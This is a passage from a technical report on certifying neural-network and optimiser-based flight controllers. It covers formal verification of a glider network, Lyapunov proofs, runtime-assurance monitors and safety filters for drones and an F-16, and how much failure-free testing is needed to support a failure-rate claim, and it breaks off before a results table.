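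### A glider with eleven hidden nodes

Kessler and colleagues applied these methods to an unfamiliar aircraft, the seed-shaped glider from the first section. They wanted to prove that, from any starting state, the glider eventually comes within a distance y* of its target line and stays there. No tool they used could handle this statement, because Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, does not accept differential equations, and CORA does not cover unlimited time. The researchers instead used Marabou to check properties of the network alone and CORA to check a closed-loop property over 20 seconds.

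| Property of the network | Result |
|---|---|
| At least y* above the line, it commands pitch down | Proved for y* of 46 or more, or 27 with the best training method |
| At least y* below the line, it commands pitch up | Proved for y* of 42 or more, whatever the training method |
| Within y* of the line and at a middling pitch angle, its command stays near neutral | Failed for every y* |
| Up to y* above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, it commands pitch up | Proved for every y* |

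The horizontal positions in the training data run from about 0.5 to 42 in the model's units. A band of 27 to 46 in the same units on either side of the line covers most of that range, and Kessler and colleagues call it too wide to be useful.

The failures do not show that the glider would misbehave. Marabou had to check every combination of the six inputs within the ranges of the training data, including some that the glider may never reach in flight. It could not exclude those combinations without the equations of motion.

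The successful results also need checking. Suppose the glider is 35 units above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly. If a network passes the first property at y* = 30, its output must be at least 0.187. If the last property holds for every y*, the output must also be at most 0.187. Both can be true only if the output is exactly 0.187 in all such states, or if the tested range contains none of them. In the second case, part of the last property is true only because it applies to no tested state.

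For the closed-loop proof, CORA had to show that the glider would be within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds. The ordinary network failed, but a network with adversarial training, which penalises large changes in output for small changes in input, passed. Kessler and colleagues caution that the second network may also have passed simply because it copied the original controller better.

Even this success covers very few starting states, because only the starting height varied, from 1.43 to 4.29 units, while the other five state variables were fixed. With wider starting sets, the computed sets grew until the program crashed. The team also had to simplify the equations of motion, divide the range of heights into smaller pieces and use time steps of 0.01 seconds, and some calculations still took more than eight hours. The main obstacle was the aerodynamics rather than the size of the network,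 which has only eleven hidden nodes. An aircraft with a conventional control law would have the same equations.

### Searching for a Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function avoids the growth of reachable sets, because a proof over a single step covers all later steps. Take the unstable plant x⁺ = 2x + u, with the law u = −1.5x clipped to the range −1 to 1. This law is also a network with two nodes:

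u = 1 − max(0, 1 + 1.5x) + max(0, 1.5x − 1).

An engineer proposes V(x) = |x| for states between −1.2 and 1.2 and uses a verifier to search for any state, other than zero, where V does not fall. The verifier returns x = 1.1, from which the plant moves to 1.2. The engineer reduces the range to −0.95 to 0.95. No counterexample exists in this range, and V falls by at least 5% at every step. The state therefore cannot leave the range, so the proof holds for unlimited time. It also locates the edge of the safe region, which the stability margins of this loop did not show.

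For systems with more states, a program can automate the exchange. It proposes a function, often a quadratic formula or another small network, and uses each counterexample to improve the next proposal. The verifier usually skips a small region around the target, where V and its decrease are both close to zero and rounding errors matter. Linear analysis can cover that region. Failure to find a function doesn't prove that none exists, because the program may have searched only functions of the wrong form.

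*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) avoids checking cases. The output of a ReLU node always lies between zero and its input, so the paper replaces the node's exact formula with this weaker statement. For a linear plant, the condition that V falls then becomes a matrix inequality, which standard software can solve for all states at once. The proof must hold for every network whose nodes satisfy the weaker statement, so it can fail even when the actual controller is stable. It is also a global proof, and no global proof is possible for an unstable plant with a limited actuator, such as the one above. Such a plant needs a separate check within a stated region.

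Their method covers implicit networks, in which node values may depend on one another in a loop. The node values η solve the equation

η = φ(Wη + Uy + b),

where y is the measurement, φ is the function each node applies, W and U are matrices of weights, and b is a list of offsets. Such an equation could have several solutions or none, which would leave the command undefined. Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove that it has exactly one if the largest eigenvalue of W, with all its entries made positive, is below 1.

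In the worked example, the plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + u and two nodes feed back on each other. The eigenvalue is 0.5, so the command is well defined. Solving the equation by hand shows that the controller is u = −1.217x, which brings the state almost to zero in one step. The matrix inequality proves stability and bounds the total cost of a flight at 1.30x², where x is the starting state. This bound is about 21% above the exact cost of 1.07x².

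### Proving where a landing ends

A landing ends when the vehicle reaches the ground, at a time not known in advance, so a proof about landing needs the vehicle's state at the ground. If an object brakes at a constant rate a from speed v₀, its speed after a distance d is √(v₀² − 2ad). The formula does not contain time, so it gives the speed at the ground no matter when the object gets there.

In *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks*, Origer, Izzo and colleagues (2024) analyse neural networks that steer spacecraft and drones. They approximate the closed loop's motion by a polynomial in the starting errors and in time, solve for the time at which an event occurs, and substitute that time back into the polynomial. The resulting polynomial gives the state at the event directly from the starting errors.

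One of their networks, with about 2,500 parameters, learned from 300,000 optimal trajectories to land a spacecraft on the asteroid Psyche. They required the spacecraft's speed to be at most 15 m/s at a height of 1 km in at least 95% of cases, given a 5% uncertainty in its starting mass. They used the polynomial to calculate the average velocity, equivalent to about 10.5 m/s, and its spread, and concluded that 98% of cases would stay within the speed limit.

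This falls between a proof and a test. The polynomial stops at the eighth order, so the range of starting errors over which it can be trusted is an estimate. Those ranges also apply to errors in one variable at a time, not to several errors together. The 98% figure also depends on assuming that the velocities are normally distributed, which adds extreme cases that may not exist. If speed varied roughly in proportion to mass, the reported spread would imply a maximum of about 14 m/s, and every case would comply. In random simulations, the network always tolerated larger errors than the polynomial method allowed, which supports the ranges.

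The approach would suit the autorotation controller of Dalamagkidis and colleagues, whose most important requirement is a maximum touchdown speed. But that controller switches abruptly when it reaches a limit, so a single polynomial is likely to be inaccurate across the switch.

### Staying close to a trusted controller

A certifier might find it easier to accept a comparison with a conventional controller. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) starts from a linear reference system with a known control law and established stability, then bounds how far the real aircraft, flown by the network, can depart from it.

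The two commands differ because the network does not copy the reference law perfectly and because the real aircraft is in a slightly different state from the reference. Zenati and Aouf express the second effect as the network's slope multiplied by the difference in state. They bound the copying error and the uncertain parts of the aircraft, then use a Lyapunov argument to find the largest deviation that these bounds allow.

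For a robot arm with a 13-node network, the limit on the deviation was 4% of the reference signals, with both measured by squaring, adding up over time and taking the square root. For a simulated Mars lander with three hidden layers of 40 nodes, the limits were 10% to 20% for the position coordinates and 1% to 2.5% for the velocities. In 100 simulated landings that started several kilometres away, the lander came down within 170 m of the target in one horizontal direction and 460 m in the other.

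These limits are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. They restrict the total deviation over a flight, but Zenati and Aouf also draw them as a band that the output stays inside at every moment, which a limit on the total does not guarantee. A deviation of 10 units that lasts a hundredth of a second has a total of only 1 by this measure. Their second theorem bounds the peak deviation, but they report no peak values for either example. Staying close to the expected output also does not guarantee a successful flight. They label one of two illustrated lander flights a failed landing, although they describe its output as inside the expected region.

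### What a certifier would still have to accept

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof covers only a model of the aircraft and the property as stated. The certifier must also accept that the model is accurate, that the list of properties is complete, and that the tool works.

The objection about the model is serious, but it also applies to stability margins, which include an allowance for model errors. A proof without such an allowance may not hold if the model is slightly wrong. In the unstable example, the proof covered states up to 0.95. If the actuator is 10% weaker than modelled, the plant moves from 0.95 to 1.0, then to 1.1, and the controller loses control of it.

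The remedy is to include the error in the property being proved. If the actuator's strength can be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.5 times the modelled value, the same function V falls at every step for all states between −0.85 and 0.85. In one respect this is stronger than a gain margin, because it allows the strength to change at every step, while a gain margin assumes that it changes once and stays there. The proof also holds when the actuator reaches its limit.

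Proofs like this could therefore replace margins in principle, but none of the studies above has done it for an aircraft. The glider analysis assumed exact equations and still air, and the asteroid calculation varied only the mass. Calafiore and El Ghaoui leave robustness margins to future work. The Keep-Close method allows for several kinds of uncertainty, but it assumes a controller that acts continuously, so it ignores the sampling and computing delays that a phase margin helps to cover. It also requires smooth networks, which rules out ReLU. Engineers can still compute ordinary margins for a trained network from its slope at a steady flight condition. For now, it makes sense to use proofs to extend those margins to states far from steady flight.

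Choosing which properties to verify is a harder problem. An explicit law lets a reviewer notice a fault that nobody thought to look for, such as a gain with the wrong sign. A verifier checks only the properties it is given, and the glider study shows that a property can be too weak to matter or partly vacuous. A reviewer can reduce this risk by asking for an example flight that satisfies each property's conditions, and by stating properties in terms of the aircraft's motion instead of the network's output.

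How much a verification tool must be trusted depends on what it produces. Anyone can check a proposed Lyapunov function with a short independent program, and Calafiore and El Ghaoui stress that their guarantees do not depend on how the controller was trained. An exact solver's report that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, because the evidence is a long search. Aviation's rules for software tools would then require evidence about the solver itself. The verified network must also be the one installed on the aircraft. CORA could not scale the glider network's inputs, so Kessler and colleagues built the scaling into the network as extra layers. An applicant would have to show that such changes do not alter the network's commands.

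### When the network is a solver with memory

Most of these methods assume that the command depends only on the current measurement. Implicit networks satisfy this assumption even though their nodes form a loop, because the controller solves the equation afresh each time. A solver that runs until it converges can be a network of this kind. For the scalar example, the converged command satisfies

u = clip((1 − 4s)u − 2sx),

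where s is now the solver's step size and "clip" restricts the result to the range −1 to 1. The uniqueness test requires 1 − 4s to lie between −1 and 1, so s must be between 0 and 0.5. A step size of 0.45 passes, and the converged command is the stable law u = −x/2, clipped at the limits.

A solver that takes only one step per cycle is a different controller from the converged network. With s = 0.45 its closed loop is unstable, as the section on stability showed. A certificate for the converged network, though correct, would therefore not apply to the program on the aircraft.

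The proof has to include the remembered command v as part of the state. With s = 0.3 and one step per cycle, the closed loop is

x⁺ = 0.4x − 0.2v,
v⁺ = −0.6x − 0.2v.

V is the larger of |x| and |v|. If both are at most 1, then after one cycle |x| is at most 0.6 and |v| is at most 0.8, so neither command limit becomes active. V falls by at least 20% per cycle for every starting state and every remembered command in that range, which proves stability there.

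Reachability tools can treat each solver iteration as another network layer, but a full-sized solver running 500 iterations per command would produce 85,000 layers over an autorotation of 170 commands. Sosnin and Tsay needed 19 minutes to compute exact bounds for four passes through a six-layer network. The autorotation problem is also nonlinear, and the proof would have to cover the stored plan and the values that enforce the stall and overspeed limits, as well as the helicopter's three state variables. A Lyapunov proof for one cycle looks more practical, if engineers can find a suitable function for the descent and treat the landing separately.

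The proof must also cover the number of solver iterations. If the solver stops when time runs out, the designer must prove that V falls for every possible number of iterations.

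## Can a monitor and a backup carry the safety case?

When engineers cannot prove enough about an optimiser or a neural network, they can limit how much safety depends on it. In runtime assurance, this complex controller normally flies the aircraft while a simple monitor checks that the aircraft stays within a safe set of states. If the aircraft is about to leave that set, a simpler backup controller takes over. Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the backup, which can both be short programs with explicit rules, but they may leave the complex controller unproved.

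According to *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, researchers proposed this arrangement in 1998 as the Simplex architecture. The backup can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a deliberate trade of performance for predictable behaviour. On US Air Force F-16s, the pilot is in effect the complex controller, and an automatic system rolls the wings level and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

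### What each part must do

The main industry document for unmanned aircraft is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269-21. ASTM, an international standards organisation, first published the practice in 2017, and ASTM's 2026 volume still contains the 2021 edition. It divides the verified part of the system into four components:

| Component | Main requirements |
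|---|---|
| Input manager | Reject invalid data, check that measurements agree with known behaviour, and report their accuracy and delay |
| Safety monitor | Detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state, and select exactly one source of commands |
| Switch | Obey only the monitor, and always pass on exactly one source |
| Recovery function (the backup) | Have a command ready at the moment of selection, use only checked data, and keep the aircraft within its bounds |

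The designer must define two boundaries. Crossing the inner one triggers the backup, and crossing the outer one means the whole system has failed. The gap between them must therefore be wide enough for everything that happens during a takeover. The designer must measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and show that the switch does not jolt the aircraft dangerously.

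The practice also requires the designer to work out the system's coverage, which is the set of operating points where engineers have verified both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can deal with it. The designer must not use the system outside this coverage. So if a backup works only above 30 m, runtime assurance provides no evidence about flight below 30 m, however good the monitor is.

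The safety assessment sets how rigorously engineers must develop the monitor, switch and backup. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to write the 2021 edition, explain that these components need the same assurance level as the function they protect. If an error in the flight controller could be catastrophic, all three must meet level A, the strictest in DO-178C. The optimiser does not have to meet level A, and a designer can change it after certification with little further approval work, which would help an operator who retrains a network.

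Nagarajan and colleagues warn against reading the practice as a way to certify complex flight controllers. The practice supports a claim that the operation is safe, but the controller remains uncertified. ASTM likewise advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor controller.

The simplest backup ends the flight. In a German Aerospace Center study of cargo drones, a monitor terminates the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area. With an independent device of this kind, the optimiser itself may not have to meet SORA's containment requirements. Most other backups have to keep the aircraft flying, so the monitor must switch to them while they still have enough room to do so.

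### When to switch

Suppose a drone must stay below 120 m and its backup can only stop a climb. Let v be the climb speed, a the deceleration that the backup can achieve, and τ the delay before the backup takes effect. The drone rises vτ during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking, so the backup needs

d = vτ + v²/(2a).

With v = 6 m/s, a = 3 m/s² and τ = 0.5 s, this is 3 + 6 = 9 m, so the monitor must switch by 111 m. The limit is 117 m at 3 m/s and 90 m at 12 m/s. A fixed trigger height would therefore be too late for fast climbs or needlessly early for slow ones.

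This calculation assumes that the climb speed stays constant during the delay, but a faulty controller might be increasing it. If the drone can accelerate upwards at b = 2 m/s², the distance becomes

d = vτ + bτ²/2 + (v + bτ)²/(2a),

which is 11.4 m. Sensors also have errors. If the true climb speed could be 0.5 m/s higher than measured and the true height 2 m greater, the total is 14.9 m, and the monitor has to switch at about 105 m. In ordinary conditions, with accurate sensors and no extra acceleration, the backup would then stop the drone at 114 m. The last 6 m are the price of covering the worst case.

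The monitor needs only a few lines of code, and engineers can trace and test each line under DO-178C. The formula does not depend on how the optimiser finds its commands, so it holds for a solver with memory, a solver that stops early and a trained network. The same switch can handle a solver that misses its deadline, if τ includes the time the monitor waits for the missing command.

The designer must also decide when to hand control back. If the monitor does so as soon as the drone is below the trigger, a faulty controller may climb again at once, and control will alternate rapidly between it and the backup. A simple remedy is to require another 5 m of clearance before returning control.

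### Altering the command instead of replacing it

A safety filter changes the complex controller's command only as much as necessary. One common design uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast h may fall as h approaches zero.

In the height example, let h be the distance left below the ceiling and w the commanded climb speed. Then h falls at the rate w, and the filter can require

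w ≤ αh.

With α = 0.5 per second, the drone may climb at up to 6 m/s when it is 12 m below the ceiling, and up to 2 m/s when it is 4 m below. The filter passes any slower command unchanged and reduces any faster one to αh. At that limit, the distance shrinks by a fixed proportion each second and never reaches zero.

However, the drone must be able to follow the reduced command. Following the limit requires a deceleration of αw, which at 6 m/s equals the 3 m/s² available. At 10 m/s the drone would need 5 m/s², so it would overshoot. For fast climbs the designer needs a barrier function that includes the stopping distance, calculated as before.

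When there are several limits and several commands, the filter finds the nearest permitted command by solving a small optimisation problem. Antonakis and Kraïem describe such a filter in *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*. It kept a simulated missile within limits on its angle of attack, load factor and actuators. The optimisation problem has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, so it is much easier to analyse than a nonlinear MPC problem.

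Finding a barrier function for a complete aircraft is hard. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoided the need for a formula by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the current state. The smallest margin along the simulated path serves as h, and the path must also end in a state from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe. Their filter then blends the two commands:

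u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = exp(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

The value of λ is almost zero far from the boundary and 1 at the boundary, so the backup has full control there. The constant β sets how early the backup's influence begins.

The filter was tested in September 2024 on a modified F-16, with a human pilot in place of a complex controller. The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn. In one test the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the filter enforced both limits. The aircraft completed all 14 test points, including some that combined height limits with a boundary on the ground and a 4 g limit.

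This is strong evidence that such filters can work on a real aircraft, since the pilot was deliberately trying to defeat the filter. But the load on the aircraft briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the actuator model was too simple. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, and the filter began to act relatively far from the floor. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more authority, but they wanted to leave the pilot some control.

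### Filters that plan ahead

A predictive safety filter considers only commands that can start a plan which respects every limit and ends in a known safe set, and it picks the one closest to the command the controller proposed. This is MPC with a different cost function, so the filter is also an optimiser without an explicit control law and has the same weaknesses as the controller it supervises.

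The designer can avoid part of this problem by separating the search for a plan from the check that the plan is safe. A short program can simulate a proposed plan and confirm that it respects the limits and ends in the safe set. If the search produces no acceptable plan in time, the aircraft continues with the last plan that passed. The safety argument then depends on the checking program and the model, and the search does not have to be proved correct.

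In *Differentiable Predictive Control for Robotics*, Viljoen, Shaw Cortez and colleagues (2024) used a predictive filter without such a check. They trained a network to fly a simulated quadcopter around a cylinder and built the safe set from the successful training flights. To save computing time, the filter acts only when the quadcopter is outside this set.

In the hardest test, the quadcopter started at 2.25 m/s straight towards the cylinder, a situation well outside its training. The network alone failed to avoid it. With the filter, the quadcopter got around. The table gives the computing time for two of the tests on a desktop processor, including the time to simulate the aircraft:

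| Controller | Ordinary start, 5 s of flight | Start towards the cylinder, 10 s of flight |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 11 s | 23 s, failed |
| Network with filter | 32 s | 73 s |
| MPC with 30 planning steps of increasing length | 330 s | 571 s |
| MPC with 2,000 equal planning steps | 11.3 hours | 16.8 hours |

The filter takes far less computation than either MPC controller, but the simulation with it still ran more than six times slower than real time. Viljoen and colleagues state that safety is not guaranteed, because the filter considers only the nearest faces of the safe set. The set is also uncertain, because it includes every state between successful training states on the assumption that those are safe too. The filter also waits until the aircraft has left the safe set, whereas runtime assurance depends on intervening before it leaves. The filter acted in time here, but a certifier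 would need proof that it always will.

*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) proposes a filter that needs no optimisation in flight. During training, an MPC controller sets bounds on the commands that a learning program may try, and the program stores transitions that respected all limits. In flight, the flight controller averages the commands stored for nearby states. The filter then uses Lipschitz constants to bound how far the next state can be from each stored result, and accepts the command if this bound is smaller than the stored result's margin to the limits.

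Consider the unstable plant x⁺ = 2x + u, with x limited to 1. Suppose a stored transition goes from 0.8 to 0.6 under the command −1, which leaves a margin of 0.4 below the limit. At x = 0.9, the result of the same command differs by at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the filter accepts it. This check depends on setting the limit correctly. If the designer had set it at 1.5, the filter would also accept −1 at x = 1.1, where control is already lost.

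They tested the method on a simulated flexible wing in turbulence, with one flap and 1,000 commands a second. These are the averages over 1,000 runs, except for flap activity, which is a median:

| | MPC | Learning alone | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest vertical movement | 8.0 mm | 8.1 mm | 6.9 mm |
| Largest angle of attack | 2.28° | 2.18° | 1.73° |
| Time for the angle of attack to settle | 0.83 s | 2.73 s | 0.98 s |
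| Change in flap command, as a share of the largest step | 0.62% | 100% | 3.43% |

The combined method handled the gusts best, though it used the flap more than MPC did. These performance figures do not show how often the filter rejected a command or whether it prevented a violation.

The safety argument has weaker points. Kostelac and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constants in flight from tiny changes to the state, which gives the local slope, not a guaranteed bound. If the filter rejects a command, the system may apply a cautious default or retrain itself on the spot, and a certifier could hardly accept retraining as a verified backup. Kostelac and colleagues also assume that a larger command always pushes the plant in the same direction. That assumption can fail for a helicopter in autorotation, where more collective pitch may at first speed up the rotor.

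### False alarms, wrong models and shared faults

A monitor that checks the aircraft ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it raises a false alarm once in a million checks, the backup takes over needlessly about every 28 hours. This hardly matters if the backup only levels the aircraft off, but it would be unacceptable if the backup were a parachute. Requiring two alarms in a row would remove most false alarms caused by brief sensor noise. It would also add a tenth of a second to the delay, in which an aircraft rising at 6 m/s climbs another 0.6 m. ASTM leaves the acceptable rate to the designer, who should state it in the system's specification.

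Errors in the model are more serious, because they can make the backup fail when the aircraft needs it. If the drone in the height example can slow at only 2 m/s² instead of 3, switching to the backup at 111 m leads to a peak of 123 m. Antonakis and Kraïem point out that models are least reliable outside the normal flight envelope, where tests are often too dangerous to fly. A backup that takes over near the edge of the envelope may have to work in those conditions. Antonakis and Kraïem propose training a model on flight data and treating a sharp rise in its uncertainty as the edge of the safe region. They have tested this only in simulation, and the rise in uncertainty shows where the data end, which may be well inside or outside the true limit.

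The monitor and backup must also keep working despite whatever made the main controller fail. If all three use a height sensor that reads 10 m too low, the backup will level the drone off at up to 130 m without an alarm. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copying the same controller onto a second computer doesn't protect against design errors. According to *GURU* (2026), nuclear engineers' main concern about shared causes of failure is software faults that affect every identical copy, and their established defence is to use different designs.

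Even a small share of common faults can dominate the result. Suppose the main controller fails once in 1,000 hours and the backup fails in 1% of takeovers. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 100,000 hours, the limit on losing control at SAIL V. If 5% of the main controller's failures also disable the backup, the combined rate is

(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01)/1,000,

or about once in 17,000 hours. That would be enough for SAIL IV but not for SAIL V, and improving the backup's own reliability could not bring it below once in 20,000 hours. An MPC designer should therefore avoid reusing the optimiser's model in the monitor without checking it separately, and should measure the most important quantities with different kinds of sensor.

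### What stands behind the last resort?

The autorotation controller of Dalamagkidis and colleagues takes over after the engine fails, so in ASTM's terms it would be a recovery function. The practice requires recovery functions to be verified, so an unproved optimiser does not qualify. The controller would need its own monitor and backup, and the backup would have to work without an engine.

A person on the ground could not react in time. A parachute could work if the helicopter is high enough for it to open. But an operator with a reliable parachute could claim credit for the parachute instead of the optimiser, and the optimiser would then serve mainly to save the helicopter.

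The remaining candidate is a simpler autorotation law. In still air, the steady descent stays below the 10.8 m/s limit for the smaller SORA credit, so the backup would only have to hold the rotor at a safe speed. Such a law could be a short formula, and engineers could compute ordinary stability margins for it.

The monitor could use the method of Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, who replace advance proof of the backup with checks in flight. In one of their case studies, neural networks keep groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, although the networks sometimes produce unsafe commands. For the helicopter, each cycle would run as follows:

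1. The optimiser proposes a blade angle.
2. The monitor simulates that command for one step, followed by the backup law all the way to the ground.
3. If the simulated rotor stays within its limits and the impact is below 10.8 m/s, the command goes to the blades.
4. Otherwise the backup takes over. It is safe to use because the previous cycle's simulation passed.

For a 17-second descent in steps of 0.01 seconds, the monitor evaluates a model with three state variables 1,700 times, so its running time is fixed. If the optimiser stopped early, settled on a false optimum or sent a poor command, the monitor would still catch any command that ruled out an acceptable landing. The designer would therefore no longer have to prove that the optimiser converges.

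The backup becomes less useful during the flare, as the rotor slows. Close to the ground, however, the helicopter needs no backup. Even if it lost all thrust at height z while sinking at v, it would hit the ground below 10.8 m/s as long as

v² + 2gz ≤ 10.8².

If it follows the line in the cost function, this holds from about 4.4 m down. Braking starts at about 9 m, so this is in doubt for roughly 0.7 seconds. The evidence for the backup would have to focus on that interval, when the solver may also not have settled.

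The scheme still depends on the model and on the first check after the engine fails. If the backup cannot land the helicopter from its state at that point, there is no earlier plan to fall back on. The designer would have to find such states, which depend on height, speed and the delay in detecting the failure, and the operator would have to avoid them in normal flight.

To earn the larger SORA credit, the backup would also have to brake before touchdown on all but the calmest days. The designer would then need a verified explicit flare law. With that law on board, the optimiser would no longer be necessary for the safety case, and its remaining benefit would be a gentler landing.

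## How much can testing show?

A tester can ignore how a controller works and count how often it fails. This closed-box approach works the same way for a written formula, a solver with memory and a trained network. If the tests are real flights, it doesn't depend on the designer's model of the aircraft either. However, it requires a large number of tests.

### From a clean record to a failure rate

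Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of trials, and one trial has no effect on another. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If a controller completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. For an emergency manoeuvre that must fail less than once in 100 uses, the exact formula gives 299 trials, all without a failure.

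*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% confidence means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. The probability that the system's failure rate is within the bound is a different quantity, which also depends on what engineers knew before the test.

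For a controller that works continuously, a trial can be an hour of flight. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calculates that demonstrating a rate below one failure in a million hours takes 3 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence and 4.6 million at 99%. The table shows how long a fleet flying 100 hours a day would need at 95% confidence.

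| Loss of control less than once in | Where the limit applies | Clean hours | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | SAIL III | 3,000 | 1 month |
| 10,000 hours | SAIL IV | 30,000 | 10 months |
| 100,000 hours | SAIL V | 300,000 | 8 years |
| 1 million hours | SAIL VI | 3 million | 82 years |
| 1 billion hours | Airliner flight controls | 3 billion | 82,000 years |

A controller that only just meets its limit has a 5% chance of the clean record it needs to pass the test. For a 90% chance, its failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the limit. At SAIL III, that means losing control about once in 28,000 hours.

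Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using data from an earlier experiment. As testers removed faults from one program, its failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions after testers removed 23 faults, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running.

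### What counts as a trial

The autorotation controller sends about 170 commands in a descent from 120 m, but the whole descent is one trial because each command affects the next state. One flight could even affect the next if the solver kept its stored plan and used it for a warm start. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a similar problem in the Linux operating system, which deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up, so one run can influence the next. A designer can keep the stored plan from linking flights by clearing it before each one.

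The trials must also be run under the conditions of real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in service be identical to the mix in the record. Their example is software that enters a maintenance mode after a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never occurred in the record but occasionally occurs in service, the software will fail in a way that the record could not have revealed, however long it was.

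Suppose 10% of real engine failures happen below 15 m, and the autorotation controller crashes in half of those cases. It then fails in 5% of all uses, yet it could pass 299 trials that all started at 60 m. If the testers drew starting heights as they occur in service, about 30 trials would start low and would almost certainly reveal the problem. Even if all 299 trials ended without a crash, the result would be an average over all heights, and the 30 low starts would show only that the failure rate there is below about 10%.

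Testers must notice every failure and record enough detail to tell what kind it was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. If the log records the software's mistakes without separating missed dangers from false alarms, an assessor who is trying to be cautious can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. They also point out that a safe outcome after an intervention does not prove that the intervention was necessary. Testing a runtime monitor on a drone would raise the same difficulty, and engineers would have to simulate what the aircraft would have done if the backup had not taken over.

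### When the controller changes

A clean record applies only to the version that flew. In the scalar example, raising the solver's step size from 0.35 to 0.45 made a stable loop unstable. Retraining a network can change its command in every state. A closed-box tester cannot tell which earlier results still apply after such a change, so the count restarts at zero.

EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) requires the designer to freeze the configuration before the test flights begin. If a later change might affect whether the hours already flown count, the designer must run extra tests to show that they still do. In extreme cases, this means repeating the whole programme.

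Engineers who examine how a controller works internally may be able to keep part of its test record. Zhao and colleagues calculated how prior confidence changes the amount of road testing a self-driving car needs. If engineers were 90% confident before any road tests that a car would cause 100 times fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, it would need 69 million miles without a death to support the claim that it was at least as safe as a human driver. The rule of three requires 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, the car would need 476 million.

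The number of further miles needed after an update depends on how confident the engineers are that the new version is no worse than the old one. The last column applies the same formula to a drone that must lose control less than once in 1,000 hours and whose first version has flown 750 hours without losing control.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles for the car | Further hours for the drone |
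|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 200 |
| 80% | 170 million | 1,900 |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more testing than the original did, partly because the strong prior confidence applied only to the original. An engineer who changes one gain in a written law might justify 99% confidence with a stability calculation, but it is hard to see what would justify that figure for a retrained network unless a verified monitor and backup stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues suggest such simple safety systems as a basis for confidence, but note that an update can change which failures those systems must catch.

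A change of surroundings also reduces the value of old evidence. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), an assessor is 90% confident that a self-driving car is at least as safe in summer as in winter. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

After a failure, a designer may want to fix the fault and start a new count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites an earlier finding that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing. With one failure, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If a SAIL III drone loses control after 500 hours, a new count requires 3,000 more hours without a failure, while keeping the failure in the record requires about 4,200. But if the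 failure comes at 2,000 hours, a new count is stricter, because keeping the failure requires only about 2,700 more hours.

### Searching for failures

Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. Even at real-time speed, 299 autorotations of 17 seconds each take less than an hour and a half. But most random trials are easy cases. Falsification is a deliberate search for conditions in which the controller fails, usually guided by a score for how close each run came to failure.

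The unstable plant x⁺ = 2x + u shows how a score can guide a search for failures. With the law u = −1.5x, clipped to between −1 and 1, the controller loses control from any x above 1. If the score is the number of steps before x falls below 0.5, it is two from x = 0.8, three from 0.9 and six from 0.99. A search that moves towards higher scores soon reaches the edge at 1. The score would be little help with a trained network that gave one wrong command in a narrow range around x = 0.3, because scores would not rise near that range.

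Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, compared search methods on a simulated car that a neural network steered along a winding track. Each method had to place three obstacles so that the car crashed. Their own method builds a tree of environments, each a small change from an earlier one. It re-simulates only the part of the drive that the change affects. The guided version favours environments where the car came close to a collision. These are averages over 20 runs:

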